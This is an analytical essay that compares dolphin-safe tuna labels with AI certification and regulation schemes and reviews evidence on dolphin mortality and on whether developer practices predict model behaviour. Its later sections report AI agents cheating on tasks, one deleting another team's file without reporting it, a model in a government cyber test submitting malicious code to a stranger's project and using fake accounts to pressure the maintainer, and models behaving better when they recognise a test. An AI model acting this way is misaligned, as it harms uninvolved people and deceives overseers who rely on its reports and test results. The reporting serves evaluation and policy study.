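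The AI mark closest to the tuna label comes from Fairly Trained, a non-profit that the composer and former AI executive Ed Newton-Rex launched in January 2024. It certifies generative models whose developers had permission to train on any copyrighted work they used, and it does not address dangerous behaviour. Like the tuna label, the mark concerns how the producer obtained its raw material, and it appeals to buyers who care about third parties, in this case musicians, writers and artists. The certified property is also a Potemkin attribute, because a listener can't reliably tell from a generated song whether the company paid for the songs it used in training.

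To qualify, a developer must train only on data that a rights holder has licensed for the purpose, that carries a suitable open licence, that is in the public domain, or that the developer owns. The developer must also check that its suppliers hold the rights they are selling, and keep records of the data it used in each training run.

The evidence is mainly the developer's own written submission, which Fairly Trained reviews. Nobody from the organisation observes what data goes into the model, so the developer is like a tuna captain certifying his own catch. But a developer that lied would take a larger risk than the captain, because training data leaves files and contracts behind, and a record company that sues can ask a court to make the developer produce them.

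Most of the first nine holders made music generators. Two months later 273 Ventures, a legal technology company, got the mark for KL3M, the first language model to receive it. Developers that train on large amounts of copyrighted text from the web, and defend this in court as fair use, could not meet the criteria without retraining their models from scratch on different data.

Fairly Trained doesn't test how a model behaves, so a certified model could give dangerous advice and keep its certification. This hardly matters for the certification's purpose, which is to prevent the use of people's work without their consent. That harm happens during training, so a developer that follows the rule avoids it. Musicians may still lose work to a model trained on licensed music, but the certification isn't meant to prevent that. By contrast, a tuna crew can follow the dolphin-safe label's rule against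 setting nets around dolphins and still kill dolphins by accident.

### A certificate that requires testing the agent

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which are systems that take actions for a user, such as issuing a refund or changing a file. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also works on insurance for such agents, launched it in 2025 and publishes its criteria, which cover security, safety, reliability and other areas. Outside testers must try to make the agent misbehave before a company can get the certificate, so documents alone are not enough. The certificate lasts a year, and the testing must be repeated at least every three months.

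The testers therefore observe the product itself, but the buyer still needs to know which attacks they tried, how many times, and what failure rate the assessor accepted. Even if a thousand relevant attempts produced no failures, the true failure rate could still be almost three in a thousand. That may be acceptable for an agent that books meetings, but not for one that can move money.

### What European law requires

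The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems in sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, which it classes as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must run a quality-management system and test the product against measures and thresholds it has set in advance. The product must then pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before the provider can put the CE mark on it. The CE mark is the general European sign that a product meets the applicable rules. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the provider does this assessment itself.

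These duties are not yet in force. The EU has postponed some of the most demanding ones until 2027 and 2028, according to CEPA. In July 2026 two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, published a standard for the quality-management duties. Once the European Commission recognises it, developers who follow it will be presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is no substitute, because it covers the general management of AI rather than the Act's specific duties.

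The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them fail, and must assess and reduce the largest risks. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to comply. A developer that signs the safety chapter writes a framework, defines the levels of risk it will accept, tests each model and decides before release whether the risk is acceptable. It then reports to the Commission's AI Office. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when the developer can't find a qualified one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

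This process produces no certificate or mark. The developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, but must explain its decision to a regulator that can challenge it. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has no comparable power over a company's objectives.

### What the American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act imposes broadly similar duties from 1 January 2027. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls this a policy commitment that developers describe for themselves, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither state requires independent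 audits. A state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but it must first discover the breach.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, which can't depend on the result. The auditor must also have technical expertise in AI safety, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The developer must give the auditor what it reasonably needs, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that this includes unredacted versions of published material.

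Lawyers describe the audit's scope slightly differently. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the Act as requiring "an independent audit of compliance" with its section on safety frameworks. Skadden describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations and an assessment of the developer's internal controls, while Latham & Watkins refers to substantial compliance with the Act's requirements. On any of these readings, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer did what it was required to do and what it promised to do. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the audit checks compliance with the developer's own published framework and does not evaluate the model's capability or the adequacy of its safeguards.

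The auditor may still have some say over the framework's contents, because a developer that leaves out a topic the Act requires its framework to address has presumably failed to comply. If the law calls for risk thresholds, a framework without any could fail an audit, while one with thresholds that are far too high would pass.

For tuna, this would mean letting each captain write his own definition of "dolphin safe", with some rules about what it had to mention, and putting an observer on board to check that he kept to it. The observer might catch a captain who broke his word, but captains who promised very little would find it easiest to comply.

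Developers have the same incentive. A promise to "carry out appropriate testing" is easy to keep, but if a developer promises that three outside biologists will each spend two weeks testing every new model, an auditor can catch it using only two biologists. Publication partly counters this incentive, since researchers and customers can read a vague framework and complain. The NYU Stern Center also wants developers to publish concrete frameworks, and it defends the audit's modest scope by arguing that safety benchmarks are still contested. That scope seems right for a first law, because an auditor who had to judge whether a framework was adequate in 2028 would have few agreed tests to use. Even a check on compliance is more than California or New York will require.

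### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What it covers | Criterion | Assessor | Evidence | Duration | Public mark | Is measured model behaviour needed to pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system within a stated scope | The standard and the company's own policies | Private certifier | Sampled records, interviews and observation | Three years, with surveillance audits | Company may announce it; no product mark | No common test or limit |
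| Fairly Trained | A generative model's training data | Data is licensed, open, public domain or owned | Fairly Trained | Mainly the developer's submission | Renewed yearly | Yes, for the certified model | No |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | Published requirements | Outside auditor and testers | Documents and adversarial tests | One year, with tests every three months | Yes, for the certified agent | Tests are required; ask what failure rate was accepted |
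| EU rules for high-risk systems | An AI system for a stated use | Requirements of the Act | Usually the provider | Technical documents and test results | Until a substantial modification | CE mark | Yes, against thresholds the provider sets |
| EU code of practice | A developer's most capable general-purpose models | The code and the developer's own risk limits | The developer, often with outside evaluators; AI Office supervises | Evaluations and a report on each model | Continuing duty | None | Yes, but the developer sets the acceptable risk |
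| California and New York | A large developer's safety framework and conduct | The law and the framework | No required auditor | Published documents and incident reports | Continuing duty | None | No common limit |
| Illinois | The same, with an outside audit | The law and the framework | Independent auditor from 2028 | Internal records and unredacted documents | Yearly audit | None; the Act has rules on publishing the report | No common limit |

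Where the last column has no common limit, a test result can still matter if the developer has committed to act on it. Suppose a company's framework commits it to withholding any model that scores above a stated level on a biological-weapons evaluation until certain safeguards are in place. An Illinois auditor would then have to look at the score to decide whether the company complied. If the framework only commits the company to "consider" the results, the auditor can do little more than confirm that it considered them. A buyer should therefore read the framework before the audit report and mark each place where a particular result would require the developer to act.

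## Testing whether the method protects dolphins

Tuna boats in the eastern tropical Pacific killed about 132,000 dolphins in 1986. In 2025 observers recorded 942 deaths. The drop can't simply be credited to the dolphin-safe label, because the boats still made more than 11,000 dolphin sets in 2025, and none of that tuna qualifies for the US label. Most of the fleet never gave up the method, but the crews got much better at letting dolphins go. Judging the label's rule against dolphin sets therefore requires knowing why the deaths fell and whether the chase does harm that observers can't count.

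### The death count since 1961

AIDCP's *Report on the International Dolphin Conservation Program* (2025) gives a figure for dolphin deaths in every year from 1979 to 2024. Analysts estimated the figures up to 1992 by applying the average number of deaths per observed set to the whole fleet. These estimates can be quite inaccurate. The 1986 estimate for northeastern spotted dolphins, for example, is 52,000, with a standard error of 8,000. Since 1993 the figures have been counts, with small corrections for a few years when some trips had no observer. The 1961 figure, from Ballance and colleagues, is rougher than any of these. The 2025 figure, from AIDCP's *Review of Dolphin Mortality Limits (DMLs) for 2025 and 2026* (2026), covers boats with a dolphin mortality limit.

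| Year | Change in the fishery or its market | Dolphin deaths | Dolphin sets with no deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Backdown spreads through the San Diego fleet | about 550,000 | not available |
| 1979 | The tuna commission starts a dolphin programme | 21,331 | not available |
| 1986 | Floodlights become compulsory on American boats | 132,169 | 38% |
| 1988 | The boycott begins and Congress tightens the rules on imports | 81,129 | 45% |
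| 1989 | | 98,451 | 45% |
| 1990 | The canners' pledge and the US label | 53,874 | 54% |
| 1991 | The US embargo on Mexican tuna | 27,127 | 62% |
| 1992 | Fishing nations agree on a death limit for each boat | 15,539 | 73% |
| 1993 | First full year after that agreement | 3,601 | 84% |
| 2001 | The AIDCP label | 2,140 | 92% |
| 2018 | First full year of the Mexican fleet's MSC certificate | 819 | 96% |
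| 2024 | | 859 | 96% |
| 2025 | | 942 | not available |

The count of dolphin deaths has changed little in fifteen years. It fell to a low of 688 in 2017 and rose to 965 in 2022. In 2024 the boats made 10,554 dolphin sets, so the 859 deaths that year come to 0.08 per set, or about one for every twelve sets. The rate was the same in 2025 and in the first seven months of 2026. The fleet-wide limit was 5,000 deaths in each of these years.

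### Why the deaths fell

Ballance and colleagues attribute the largest reductions in dolphin deaths to changes in gear and fishing practice. By 1975 crews were using backdown to release about 95% of the dolphins they caught, and were releasing another 3% in other ways. Harold Medina's panel of finer mesh (2-inch instead of the usual 4¼-inch) had been reducing entanglement since 1971. By 1979, eleven years before the label was introduced, yearly deaths were 96% below their 1961 peak.

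Releasing 98% of the dolphins still left many dead. In the late 1990s, boats encircled about 2.3 million spotted and spinner dolphins a year, and 2% of that number would be 46,000 deaths.

Dolphin deaths then rose again, although the techniques were well known. In 1986, 132,000 dolphins died, six times as many as in 1979. Many owners had registered their boats in other countries or gone to fish elsewhere, partly because of stricter American rules in 1981, and boats from other nations were joining the fishery. Some of the rise may come from better counting, because observers did not ride on a large share of foreign trips until the late 1980s. Even so, a toll this high fifteen years after the first Medina panel suggests that gear alone did not solve the problem, and that captains also needed a reason to use it well on every set.

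The 1992 agreement, reached in La Jolla, California, supplied one in the form of a mortality limit for each boat. Under a single limit for the whole fleet, a careless captain can use up everybody's allowance, whereas under a limit for each boat he uses up only his own. Such limits need somebody to count the deaths, and in 2024 an observer sailed on all 1,052 trips by large seiners. (Whether observers always record what they see is a separate problem.)

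Dolphin deaths fell by 77% between 1992 and 1993, the steepest one-year drop in the series. Better handling of the net seems to explain more of this drop than better equipment does. On trips covered by the tuna commission's observers, major equipment failures affected 9.4% of dolphin sets in 1993, almost exactly the same share as in 1986. But net collapses, in which the sides of the net come together and trap dolphins, fell from 29% of sets to 13%. Captains had been attending seminars on how to avoid collapses since the early 1980s, and they may have started applying the lessons when their own fishing season depended on it.

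However, the limits can't explain most of the fall, because deaths had already dropped by 84% between 1989 and 1992. The share of dolphin sets with no deaths rose from 45% to 73% over the same three years, so the drop didn't come only from boats making fewer of these sets. During those years, the canners made their pledge, and the US introduced its label and embargoed tuna from Mexico and later from eleven other countries.

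A defender of the label can therefore reply that the gear and limits reduced the deaths, but that foreign fleets adopted them because they were losing American customers. Ballance and colleagues largely accept this, since they trace the La Jolla agreement to the wish to get back into the American market. The International Marine Mammal Project, Earth Island Institute's campaign for whales and dolphins, goes further and estimates that the label saves 90,000 dolphins a year in the eastern tropical Pacific. That is nearly the entire drop from the 1987 to 1989 average of about 93,000 deaths a year to today's toll. The estimate holds only if nothing else would have brought the deaths down without the label.

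The dates show that the label had no part in the fall in dolphin deaths before 1979, and that vessel limits had little or no part in the fall before 1992. But they can't separate the label's effect from that of the embargoes, because both closed the same market within months of each other. The label's main test was the fishing method, whereas the embargoes depended on results. Under amendments that Congress passed in 1984 and 1988, a country could export its tuna to the United States if its fleet's dolphin deaths were comparable with those of American boats.

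Most foreign fleets kept making dolphin sets but killed far fewer dolphins, which the embargo rewarded and the label did not. They may also have hoped to bargain for a looser label. Pressure from the American market probably sped up the fall in dolphin deaths a good deal. There is much less reason to think that the pressure had to be a rule against a method. A rule about deaths, backed by the same market, might have worked as well.

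The vessel limits now give most captains little reason to improve further. Each year AIDCP divides a total limit of 4,900 dolphin deaths among the boats that ask for a share. Fewer boats have asked, so the limit for each one has risen from 41 in 2024 to 45 in 2025 and 47 in 2026. The average boat killed between nine and ten dolphins in 2025, and no boat exceeded its limit in 2024. Each dolphin stock also has its own limit, and the one for eastern spinner dolphins is tighter, with 40% of it used by late September 2025. Anybody who sets an outcome limit for an AI model should expect that it, too, will come to give developers little reason to improve, and should decide in advance when to lower it.

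### Harm that observers can't count

The case for the stricter US label depends on what happens to dolphins after they swim away, which biologists have studied using several kinds of data.

Carcasses provide one kind of evidence. Researchers analysed 77,361 spotted dolphins that died in 9,397 sets between 1973 and 1990. A female that is producing milk should have a dependent calf close by, so they compared the number of these females with the number of calves killed in the same sets. Between 75% and 95% of the females had no calf among the dead. The number of missing calves ranged from a few dozen to 8,300 a year. If all of them died, the true number of dead calves was 14% higher than the observers' figure.

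The 75–95% covers only dead mothers, so it does not measure the share of calves that mothers lose in every chase. These mothers' calves were orphans wherever they were, and some may have been in the net and escaped alive. Orphaning of this sort has become rare along with adult deaths. It is more worrying if the calves had already fallen behind during the chase, because the same thing could then happen in a set where every adult goes free. This could plausibly happen because a young dolphin swims close beside its mother, which saves the calf effort but makes the mother work harder, and the pair may not be able to keep this up in a fast and chaotic chase.

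A small risk of this kind matters more the more often boats chase each dolphin. Government scientists divided the average numbers of dolphins chased and captured per year from 1998 to 2000 by the estimated population. Boats chased the average northeastern spotted dolphin 10.6 times a year and captured it 3.2 times. For eastern spinner dolphins, the figures were 5.6 and 0.7. These are averages, so some dolphins must have been chased and captured much more often. The dolphins' behaviour also suggests repeated encounters. On a research cruise in 1976, scientists saw dolphins apparently hide underwater from an approaching seiner and, once caught, move to the escape end of the net before backdown began. Later work found that such evasion had increased over time and was strongest where boats fished most.

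Two other studies examined whether fishing affects breeding. Researchers measured hormones in 212 skin and blubber samples collected from female spotted dolphins between 1998 and 2003. In schools with more fishing nearby, fewer of the females were pregnant, and pregnant females had met fewer recent sets than the others. A second team studied photographs of whole schools taken from a research helicopter between 1987 and 2003. In years with more sets, calves made up a smaller share of spotted dolphin schools and seemed to leave their mothers at a smaller size. The team found neither pattern in spinner dolphins. The spotted dolphin result may be a coincidence, or spinner dolphins may suffer less because boats catch them less often.

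Three studies from the 1980s and 1990s found that dolphins had lower reproductive rates where there was more fishing. These studies are perhaps the most telling, because the researchers expected the opposite. Animals in a depleted population normally breed faster and mature earlier, since there are fewer of them to share the food.

This evidence doesn't prove that the chase causes the harm, and Ballance and colleagues say that nobody has established the cause. Pregnant dolphins might avoid the places where boats fish, or captains might prefer schools that happen to contain fewer of them. But carcasses, blubber samples and aerial photographs have different weaknesses, and their results are consistent for spotted dolphins. The chase probably does cause these dolphins to lose some of their young, though nobody knows how many.

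### No population estimate since 2006

If the hidden losses are large, the dolphin populations should be failing to recover. In 1993 scientists estimated that eastern spinner dolphins were at 44% of their numbers before the fishery began, and northeastern spotted dolphins at 19%. They had to reconstruct the original numbers because nobody had surveyed the dolphins before the 1970s. US law treats a stock as depleted when it is below 60% of what its habitat can support, so both stocks qualified. Most of the fall in dolphin deaths had happened by 1993. If everybody had waited for these estimates before acting, the stocks would have been even smaller.

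With so few recorded deaths, US government scientists expected the populations to grow by about 4% a year. But after surveys from 1998 to 2000, the best estimates were only 1.7% a year for the spotted dolphins and 1.4% for the spinners, and the surveys were too imprecise to rule out zero growth.

The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC), which provides AIDCP's secretariat, disputed the expectation. It wrote to the US Secretary of Commerce that the scientists' figure was too high, and that slow growth was to be expected in populations in the hundreds of thousands with low recorded deaths. If that is right, there is no shortfall for hidden deaths to explain. The argument is difficult to test, because nobody has measured how fast these stocks grow when boats leave them alone. A change in the ocean could also explain the lack of recovery. Researchers who modelled it found equal support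 for the fishery and the ecosystem as the cause. The commission's argument also doesn't explain the breeding evidence, because a naturally slow growth rate would not make pregnancies rarer near fishing boats.

By a rough calculation, about three hidden deaths or missed births per set would account for the spotted dolphins' entire shortfall in growth. The population grew 2.3 percentage points a year less than expected, and each dolphin was chased an average of 10.6 times a year. That works out to one death or missed birth for about every 460 times a boat chased a dolphin, or about three in an average chase of some 1,300 dolphins. Observers now record one death in twelve sets, and they would have little chance of noticing a few calves missing from a herd that size.

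Surveys in 2003 and 2006 produced higher population estimates. The estimated growth rate was still not clearly different from zero, but a model that combined the surveys with the recorded deaths indicated that both stocks were increasing. The surveys then stopped, and ten years later a paper for a commission workshop, *Data Available for Assessing Dolphin Population Status in the Eastern Tropical Pacific*, called the populations' status "ambiguous" and reported that there were no reliable indicators for tracking them.

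AIDCP's annual report compares dolphin deaths in 2024 with population estimates from a model of the years 1986 to 2006, a mismatch that a casual reader could easily miss. The report's table lists 911,177 northeastern spotted dolphins and 790,613 eastern spinners, from which AIDCP calculates that the fishery killed 0.02% and 0.04% of them, respectively. The age of the estimates hardly matters for judging recorded deaths. If there were really half as many spinners, 300 deaths would still be less than 0.1% of them, far too few to hold back a healthy population. But old estimates are a serious problem for detecting unseen harm, because it could only show up as a population that isn't growing as it should.

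Cost is the main obstacle to surveying the dolphins. Ballance and colleagues put the cost of a one-year survey with two ships at $11–15 million, while observers on every large boat cost about $1.6 million a year. One survey would cost as much as seven to nine years of observers, and its results would not be very precise. Data from the fishing boats can't replace a survey because crews go where they expect to find dolphins and keep changing how they search. Ballance and colleagues also suspect that the heavy emphasis on counting deaths has drawn attention and money away from studying living dolphins.

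The evidence of unseen harm is good enough to justify the US label's rule against dolphin sets. But the rule only protects dolphins from boats that follow it, and dolphin sets still supplied 69% of the yellowfin catch in 2024. Twenty years after the last survey, nobody can say whether the populations have recovered under this mixture of rules. If an AI certificate requires a practice because the harm is hard to see, nobody could tell whether that harm had gone down either, unless somebody funds a way to measure it from the start.

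### Filming calves and swabbing dolphins

Two research projects are meant to fill the gaps. The first, the IATTC's *Cow-calf separation study*, examines whether present-day fishing permanently separates dolphin mothers from their calves. The commission calls this "an open question" in its description of the study. Its staff have had such a study on their list since 2003, but the AIDCP's budget never covered it, and the tuna industry eventually paid for it.

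*Update on Ongoing Dolphin Research Projects at IATTC/AIDCP* (Pearson, Castro and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team flies drones over the herd to film mothers with calves during the chase, encirclement and backdown. The team practised on common dolphins off Portugal in 2023, then made three trips on working tuna boats, two Mexican and one Panamanian, the last in spring 2025. Over 61 days of work at sea, they filmed 37 chases, 70 encirclements and 70 backdowns, and followed calves in 66 of the 70 sets.

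The sample should be large enough to show whether chases split up several mother-calf pairs per set, which is about what it would take to explain the whole shortfall in growth. The drones should have filmed such separations repeatedly, provided they could follow enough of the calves in each herd. But they could miss a rarer problem. Even if the team saw no separation in any of the 37 chases, the true share of chases that separate a pair could be as high as 8%. With 10,554 dolphin sets in a year, that would be about 840 lost calves, nearly as many as all the deaths that observers recorded in 2024. Biologists most suspect that calves get lost during the chase, which is also the part of the operation that the drones filmed least.

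By October 2025 the team had submitted its report on the Mexican trips to the commission's staff for internal review, according to AIDCP's *Dolphin research projects* (2025). It planned to publish estimates of how often separation happens by the end of that year, and to present the effect on population growth to the commission's scientific committee in June 2026. IATTC's *Provisional Agenda* (2026) for that meeting lists a dolphin research update on 11 June. Anyone choosing between the two labels should look up those estimates first. They should also check how long the drones could follow a calf after the net opened, because a mother and calf that lose contact for ten minutes may well find each other again.

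The second project attempts to count the dolphins without a ship survey. Close-kin mark-recapture uses DNA to look for relatives among sampled animals. The smaller the population, the more parent–offspring pairs a random sample of a given size is likely to contain. In the simplest case, with *N* adults in the population, *a* adults in the sample and *j* young in the sample, the expected number of pairs is 2*aj*/*N*, because each young dolphin has two parents. With half a million adults in the population, a sample of 1,000 adults and 1,000 young would contain about four pairs, too few for a useful estimate. A sample of 5,000 of each would contain about a hundred.

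Taking biopsies from thousands of wild dolphins is impractical, so the researchers want to collect skin by rubbing the animals with kitchen-style scouring pads as they leave the net. Swenson, Bernard and colleagues (2026), in *Close-Kin Mark-Recapture (CKMR) to Assess Population Abundance of ETP Dolphins*, tested the pads on 20 dolphins that had died in the fishery, 14 spinners and six spotted, taking four swabs and one biopsy from each. The swabs yielded plenty of DNA. At the eight genetic markers the team checked, each dolphin's in-water swab matched its biopsy, with no sign of contamination from other animals. The DNA's quality varied from swab to swab and was well below that of the biopsies. It is good enough to identify a parent and its offspring, but the team does not yet know whether it is good enough to identify half-siblings, which would add many more usable pairs. They recommended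 "cautiously proceeding" to the second phase.

In October 2025 the member governments set aside $810,800 for that phase, on condition that swabbing proved feasible, in AIDCP's *Funding for the Close-Kin Mark-Recapture Research Project to Assess Population Abundance* (2025). Researchers plan to try the pads on live dolphins, collect tissue from 50 to 100 dead ones of each species, and develop a genetic test that a laboratory can run in bulk. Because the method samples dolphins that boats have just caught, it may miss animals that have learned to evade the nets, and the researchers will have to allow for that. Work on developing and trying out the test is scheduled to continue until December 2027, and the full-scale sampling that could produce a population estimate would come after that.

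## Testing whether a developer's methods predict how its models behave

The AI developers with the best-graded safety practices also tend to have the models that cheat least in tests. But comparable results exist for only a handful of developers, and two models from the same company can differ more than two companies do. Models are in one way easier to study than the dolphins were, because people can test a model's behaviour directly, while nobody has surveyed the dolphins since 2006.

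### Grading the developers' practices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a recent and fairly broad source on developers' practices. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, from public documents and from a survey about matters such as whistleblower protection and outside testing. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, weighting the evidence as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, got an F.

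These grades partly reflect how the models behave. The evidence included benchmark results, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers told the French company Mistral to improve its weak scores on safety tests. Comparing the overall grade with behaviour is therefore slightly circular, because having well-behaved models could be enough to raise a developer's grade. The separate grades for safety frameworks and governance are closer to what an auditor of methods would look at. On both, the reviewers ranked the four companies in the same order as they did overall, from Anthropic down to xAI, so benchmark results are unlikely to be the whole reason for the ranking.

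The reviewers also depended heavily on what companies chose to publish or report in the survey. They noted that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct. Several developers had published fuller frameworks, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. An average grade does not show when a company has improved its documents and lowered its standards in the same year.

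### Measuring how often agents cheat

For behaviour, one source is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It has results for 20 models on a test of reward hacking, which means cheating on a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a line that the agent should have respected. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent whose job was to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

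The test has 25 scenarios across 11 environments. Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times, calculates how often the agent cheated in each scenario, and averages the 25 rates. An agent can therefore average 8% by cheating occasionally in every scenario, or by always cheating in two and never in the other 23. A buyer whose work resembles one of those two scenarios would want to know which kind of agent it is. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so the buyer can partly tell.

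| Developer | Overall practice grade | Frameworks | Governance | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C− | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C− | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
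| xAI | F | D | F | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, though Google DeepMind made both. A company-wide certificate would describe the two models identically. Some difference is natural, since they belong to different generations and Flash is Google's name for its smaller, cheaper models. But the gaps can also be large within a generation. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Gray Swan lists only six days before Neon, cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice as often as Neon.

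A defender of method certificates could reply that Google DeepMind improved its methods between the two generations, and that the drop in cheating is evidence that the methods work. That may well be true, but the certificate would then have to name the model and the methods used on it, because a customer still running the older model doesn't benefit from the improvement.

The smaller differences in the table may be chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives its confidence interval as 1.2% to 7.8%. The top of that range nearly reaches Neon's score, which may have some error too. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 4.1% and 50.9%. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

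### What four developers can prove

Ranking developers by their lowest cheating rate in the table puts OpenAI first, followed by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The practice grades give the same order, except that Anthropic comes ahead of OpenAI. Of the 24 ways to rank four companies, four match the grades at least this closely (the identical order and the three that swap one pair of neighbours), so agreement this close would turn up one time in six even if practices had nothing to do with cheating. A perfect match would turn up one time in 24. If Gemini 3.8 Flash represents Google DeepMind instead of its lowest-rate model, the company drops below xAI.

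Running the same models more often would hardly help, because it would measure each model's cheating rate more precisely but still leave only four companies to compare. The companies also differ in many ways besides their practices. One with many experienced researchers can both write a detailed safety framework and spend a long time training its models not to cheat, so good frameworks and good behaviour could occur together even if the frameworks had no effect.

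The timing slightly supports the grades. The reviewers considered evidence only up to June, and the best-scoring models came out in November, so nobody could have fitted the grades to these results.

The ranking also depends on which misbehaviour is tested. On indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read, Faisal reports that the ranking reverses and that Google's newest models are among the most resistant. On help with biological weapons, the order again roughly matches the grades. Gray Swan puts the chance of bypassing the safeguards in one attempt at 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

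In a better experiment, a developer could train two versions of a model, apply the practice in question to only one, and give both to outside testers who don't know which is which. That would work for training methods, but not for a practice such as giving a named person the power to stop a release, which changes nothing until that person uses the power. To study practices like that, researchers would have to look at releases that somebody delayed or cancelled, and at what the company's tests had found. Companies rarely have much reason to publish this information.

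### An attack during a British test

Anthropic has the best overall grade of the nine companies and has held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate since 2025. In July 2026 one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, attacked a real person's software project.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could break into computer systems. Each agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and AISI's *Incident Report* says they contained the incident within about an hour. They found that in 10 of 122 runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the internet. Nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of the 19 separate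 actions reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a project unrelated to the exercise, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

The test conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the safeguards against cyberattacks. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes in its summary of AISI's technical report that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. The results show that Mythos 5's training did not reliably stop it from attacking a stranger under these conditions, but the rate of nine runs in 43 does not estimate how often the model would do this for an ordinary customer.

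Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the moment before the attack in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 still attacked in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when they asked it directly about the attack, with enough of the new information in the summary, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. An assessor who only asked the model what it would be wrong to do could therefore have passed it.

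The same team then put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
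| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's models alone span the whole range from 0% to 60%, a wider spread than Gray Swan found among Google's models. The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better than it, while OpenAI's models got worse from one release to the next. GPT-6 Astra is an earlier version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI may have fixed something between the two versions, or the two tests may measure different things.

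The improvement in the Claude models is hard to interpret. The newer models noted more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test of their conduct, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from this and how much from better training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a point of disagreement between Anthropic and AISI. GPT-6 Astra may instead have attacked more readily than it would have on the real internet, because in 89% of runs it wrote that its tool results were made up.

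The incident is strong evidence that good practices don't prove good behaviour, but weaker evidence against the practices themselves. Letting a government institute test a model with its safeguards off is a safety practice, and so are sharing the records afterwards and publishing an analysis, as Anthropic did. A developer that let nobody test its models would have no such incident on record, so a buyer who compared companies by their number of known incidents would favour the secretive ones.

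### Certificates in hospitals and factories

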